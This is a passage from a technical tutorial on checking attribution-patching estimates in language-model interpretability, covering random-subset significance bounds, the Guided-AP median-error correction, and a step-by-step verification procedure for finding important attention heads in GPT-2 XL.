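5. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that include it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. Call the difference d.
6. Find the smallest threshold θ for which the data rule out an effect of θ or more for every component, at a chosen level of confidence.

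Step 6 uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages. For each component, the test statistic is

t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of subsets with and without the component, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of their effects. A large t means that |d| would be surprisingly small if the true effect were θ. The method uses the component with the weakest evidence to set θ. It needs no further correction for the number of components, because it draws its conclusion only if every component passes.

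In a hypothetical example, suppose we patch 10,000 subsets with p = 0.03, so that each component is in about 300 of them. Patching subsets that include a given component changes the metric by 0.06 on average, and patching the others changes it by 0.04, so d is 0.02. If the standard deviation is 0.35 in both groups, the standard error of d is about 0.0205. At 99% confidence, the component's effect is below 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.0205 ≈ 0.068. With four times as many subsets and the same d, the bound would be about 0.044.

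When Kramár and colleagues tried this on a single prompt pair, the bound fell to the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. On a set of prompt pairs with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as they added subsets. The method saves particularly many runs on a set of pairs, because each patched run uses only one pair, while verifying 1,024 components takes 1,024 runs for every pair.

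If the bound is too high, the natural next step is to patch the components with the largest |d| one at a time. These differences don't depend on gradients, so they can reveal a component that attribution patching missed.

### When random subsets mislead

The method assumes that effects are roughly additive, meaning that patching a subset changes the metric by the sum of its members' separate effects. Random subsets can reveal opposite effects even though these sometimes cancel. If A has an effect of +2 and B has an effect of −2, the two always cancel in a fixed group that contains both. In random subsets, B is equally likely to be present whether or not A is, so B adds noise to d for A but doesn't bias it.

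Interactions do bias it. Suppose A has an effect of 0.6 alone, but each of 100 other components reduces A's contribution by 0.2 when we patch them together. This might happen if patching the others already destroys the behaviour, leaving A little to change. With p = 0.03, a subset contains three of the 100 on average, and they cancel A's effect completely. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact only in pairs,

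expected d = effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all others)

In this example, the expected d is 0.6 − 0.03 × 20 = 0, so the test could give a low bound with high confidence even though A has a large effect. Repeating the test with a smaller p would expose the problem, because the expected d is 0.4 when p = 0.01.

Smaller subsets take more runs to give the same number of observations per component. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of what individual attention heads do, first removed 32 heads at a time by setting them to zero, in 256 runs. It then removed only 8 at a time, in 1,024 runs, to reduce the side effects of removing so many at once. Both designs make 8,192 removals in total.

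The t-test also assumes that the subset effects are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to be true, but they suggest a bootstrap test as a more reliable alternative that takes more compute. The t-test can also miss a component whose effect changes sign between prompts, because d averages signed effects over prompts.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on additivity, but uses it to find the heads that a task needs. Choosing k heads greedily from N takes N × k evaluations, because each choice requires a new sweep over the heads. The paper's method needs far fewer evaluations because it also assumes that only a few heads matter.

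### Correcting the unmeasured estimates

The random-subset test limits how large a missed effect can be, but leaves the estimates themselves unchanged. Guided-AP, which *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* introduced in October 2026, uses a small number of exact patches to correct the rest. It works because many components' errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. In the main experiments, Guided-AP had a budget of 256 measurements per layer:

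1. Estimate every effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the absolute size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Choose eight components at random from each group and patch these 64 one at a time.
4. Subtract each one's estimate from its measured effect, and take the median of these errors.
5. Spend the other 192 measurements on the largest estimates outside the sample.
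6. Use the measured effect wherever there is one. Add the median error to every other estimate.

This invented example has six components and a budget of four measurements. We divide the components into three pairs by estimate size, and the random sample is B, D and F.

| Component | Estimate | Measured effect | Error | Treatment | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | Patched as largest remaining estimate | 1.2 |
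| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | Patched in sample | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | Shifted | 0.7 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | Patched in sample | 0.6 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | Shifted | 0.4 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 | Patched in sample | 0.3 |

The errors in the sample are −0.4, +0.2 and +0.2, with a median of +0.2. After the shift, C is exactly right and E is off by 0.1, so the total error is 0.1. Patching the four largest estimates instead would leave E and F uncorrected, with a total error of 0.5. Shifting by the mean of the sampled errors would correct nothing, because that mean is zero.

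The sample should also include small estimates. If we patched the four largest estimates and used their median error, −0.1, to shift E and F, the total error would rise to 0.7. In the paper's experiments, a shift learned from the largest estimates also increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task. On indirect objects in Gemma-2-9B, the error nearly doubled.

Guided-AP was more accurate than using the same running time to patch wherever the estimates were largest. In Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17% on indirect objects, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

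Effects this small are sensitive to rounding. When the paper compared the same Gemma estimates with effects whose final step used 64-bit arithmetic, the gains fell to 10%, 15% and 23%. They returned to 16%, 20% and 25% when the measurements that the correction relies on also used 64-bit arithmetic.

A shared shift is still a poor way to find false negatives. A neuron with an estimate of 0.01 and an effect of 1 gets the same small adjustment as its neighbours unless it is in the sample. If 64 of the 14,336 neurons in a Gemma-2-9B layer are sampled, each has about a 0.4% chance of being included. Guided-AP improves the magnitudes but doesn't replace the random-subset test.

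### When the correction doesn't pay

Every measurement in the random sample is one that we can't spend on a large estimate. The paper proves an exact formula for the trade-off at equal numbers of measurements:

total error saved = benefit of the best shared shift − loss from estimating that shift − error that the displaced measurements would have removed

In the six-component example, the best shift lowers the total error of C and E from 0.5 to 0.1, so the formula's first term is 0.4. The sample gives such a shift, so the second term is zero. The third is also zero, because patching F instead of C removes an equally large error. The formula therefore gives a reduction of 0.4, which matches the fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If the unmeasured errors were evenly split between positive and negative, the best shift would be close to zero and the sample would usually not be worth measuring.

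Whether the correction saves time also depends on the accuracy required. For a total error of at most 1% of the total effect in Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

| Task | Guided-AP | Patching the largest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2.08 s per layer | 16.37 s (2,416 patches) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.25 s per layer | 0.43 s (32 patches) |
| Factual completion | Missed the target, with 1.20% error | 21.84 s (5,664 patches) |

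With a target of 2%, the plain estimates needed no correction.

### Size for choosing, sign for correcting

Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next. In a second version of Guided-AP, the researcher patches components on calibration prompts, then uses the errors found there to help choose which components to patch on later prompts, or to correct the later estimates without patching. These two uses need different information.

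Suppose head X has errors (true effect minus estimate) of +1, −1, +1 and −1 on four prompts, while head Y has an error of +0.3 on all of them. We can correct Y without patching it by adding 0.3 to its estimate. X's errors average zero, so no fixed correction can help and we should patch X on each new prompt. What we choose to measure should therefore depend on the expected absolute error after correction.

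A correction reduces an average error only if it has the same sign as the error and is less than twice as large. For Y, where the average error is 0.3, any correction between 0 and 0.6 helps, while one of −0.1 or 0.7 makes the estimate worse.

Corrections worked very well for average effects on factual completion. The paper made 1,600 measurements on 50 calibration prompts, covering only 13% to 18% of the heads, and added each measured head's average error to its average gradient estimate over 100 new prompts. This reduced the error of these averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any measurements on the new prompts. Using the same 1,600 measured effects to replace the gradient estimates instead of correcting them gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

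On indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%. Calibration had favoured prompts on which a head's estimate was large, and the head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on others. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias.

Learning which heads to patch also gave mixed results compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates. With 16 patches per prompt, it lowered the error on indirect objects by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion, it raised the error by about a fifth in both models, because the heads with the largest estimates already had the largest errors.

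Where corrections to the averages helped, the paper projects that they would save as much computation as calibration used after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learned selection with 16 patches per prompt would need 1,900 to 24,000 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, patching the largest estimates was the better choice in every case.

### A procedure for one analysis

Suppose we want to find the important heads in GPT-2 XL on one pair of 100-token prompts, scoring each head separately at every position. Patching every head at every position would take 120,000 forward passes. The following sequence takes about 10,350, counting each backward pass as two forward passes. The numbers of patches are illustrative.

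| Step | Passes | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate every effect | 4 | None |
| 2. Repeat the estimates in float32 | 4 | Rounding error |
| 3. Run GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time | 49 | Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel |
| 4. Patch 64 components at random, with equal numbers from eight groups by estimate size | 64 | Estimates that are unreliable throughout the model |
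| 5. Patch the 200 largest estimates | 200 | Overestimated components |
| 6. Patch 10,000 random subsets of the rest | 10,000 | Large effects missed by the ranking |
| 7. Patch every combination of the five most important components | 26 | Interactions among them |

The precision check comes early because rounding can distort both the patches and the estimates. If step 2 changes the results substantially, the later steps should also use float32. An analysis of queries and keys should also recompute the attention softmax, which adds less than two passes of compute.

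The random sample comes before the shortlist because a ranking is of little use if the estimates are unrelated to the measured effects, as Wulff and Cangelosi found in one of the two robot models they tested. For some changes to the instruction, their estimates were reasonably good in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones, so the sample should include components from all depths. If agreement is poor, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching fixed groups of components for a single prompt pair, or random subsets for a larger set of prompts. If agreement is good but most errors have the same sign, the median from step 4 can correct the remaining magnitudes.

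Step 5 should come before step 6, because removing the largest effects from the random subsets makes their results less noisy and the bound tighter. Step 6 accounts for nearly all the passes, but a researcher who only needs to find a few important components can skip it. Running 2,500 subsets instead of 10,000 would roughly double the margin of error.

Step 7 follows *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, which measured all 31 combinations of each selected set of five heads. Step 5 already measured the effect of each head on its own, so 26 combinations remain to be measured.

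With 100 prompt pairs, the estimates take 400 passes, verifying 200 components on every pair takes 20,000, and the random-subset test can still use 10,000 in total. Measuring everything would take 12 million. We can skip GradDrop with this many pairs. Bootstrap resampling can test whether the shortlist depends on a few prompts, and it needs no further passes because it reuses the stored estimates.
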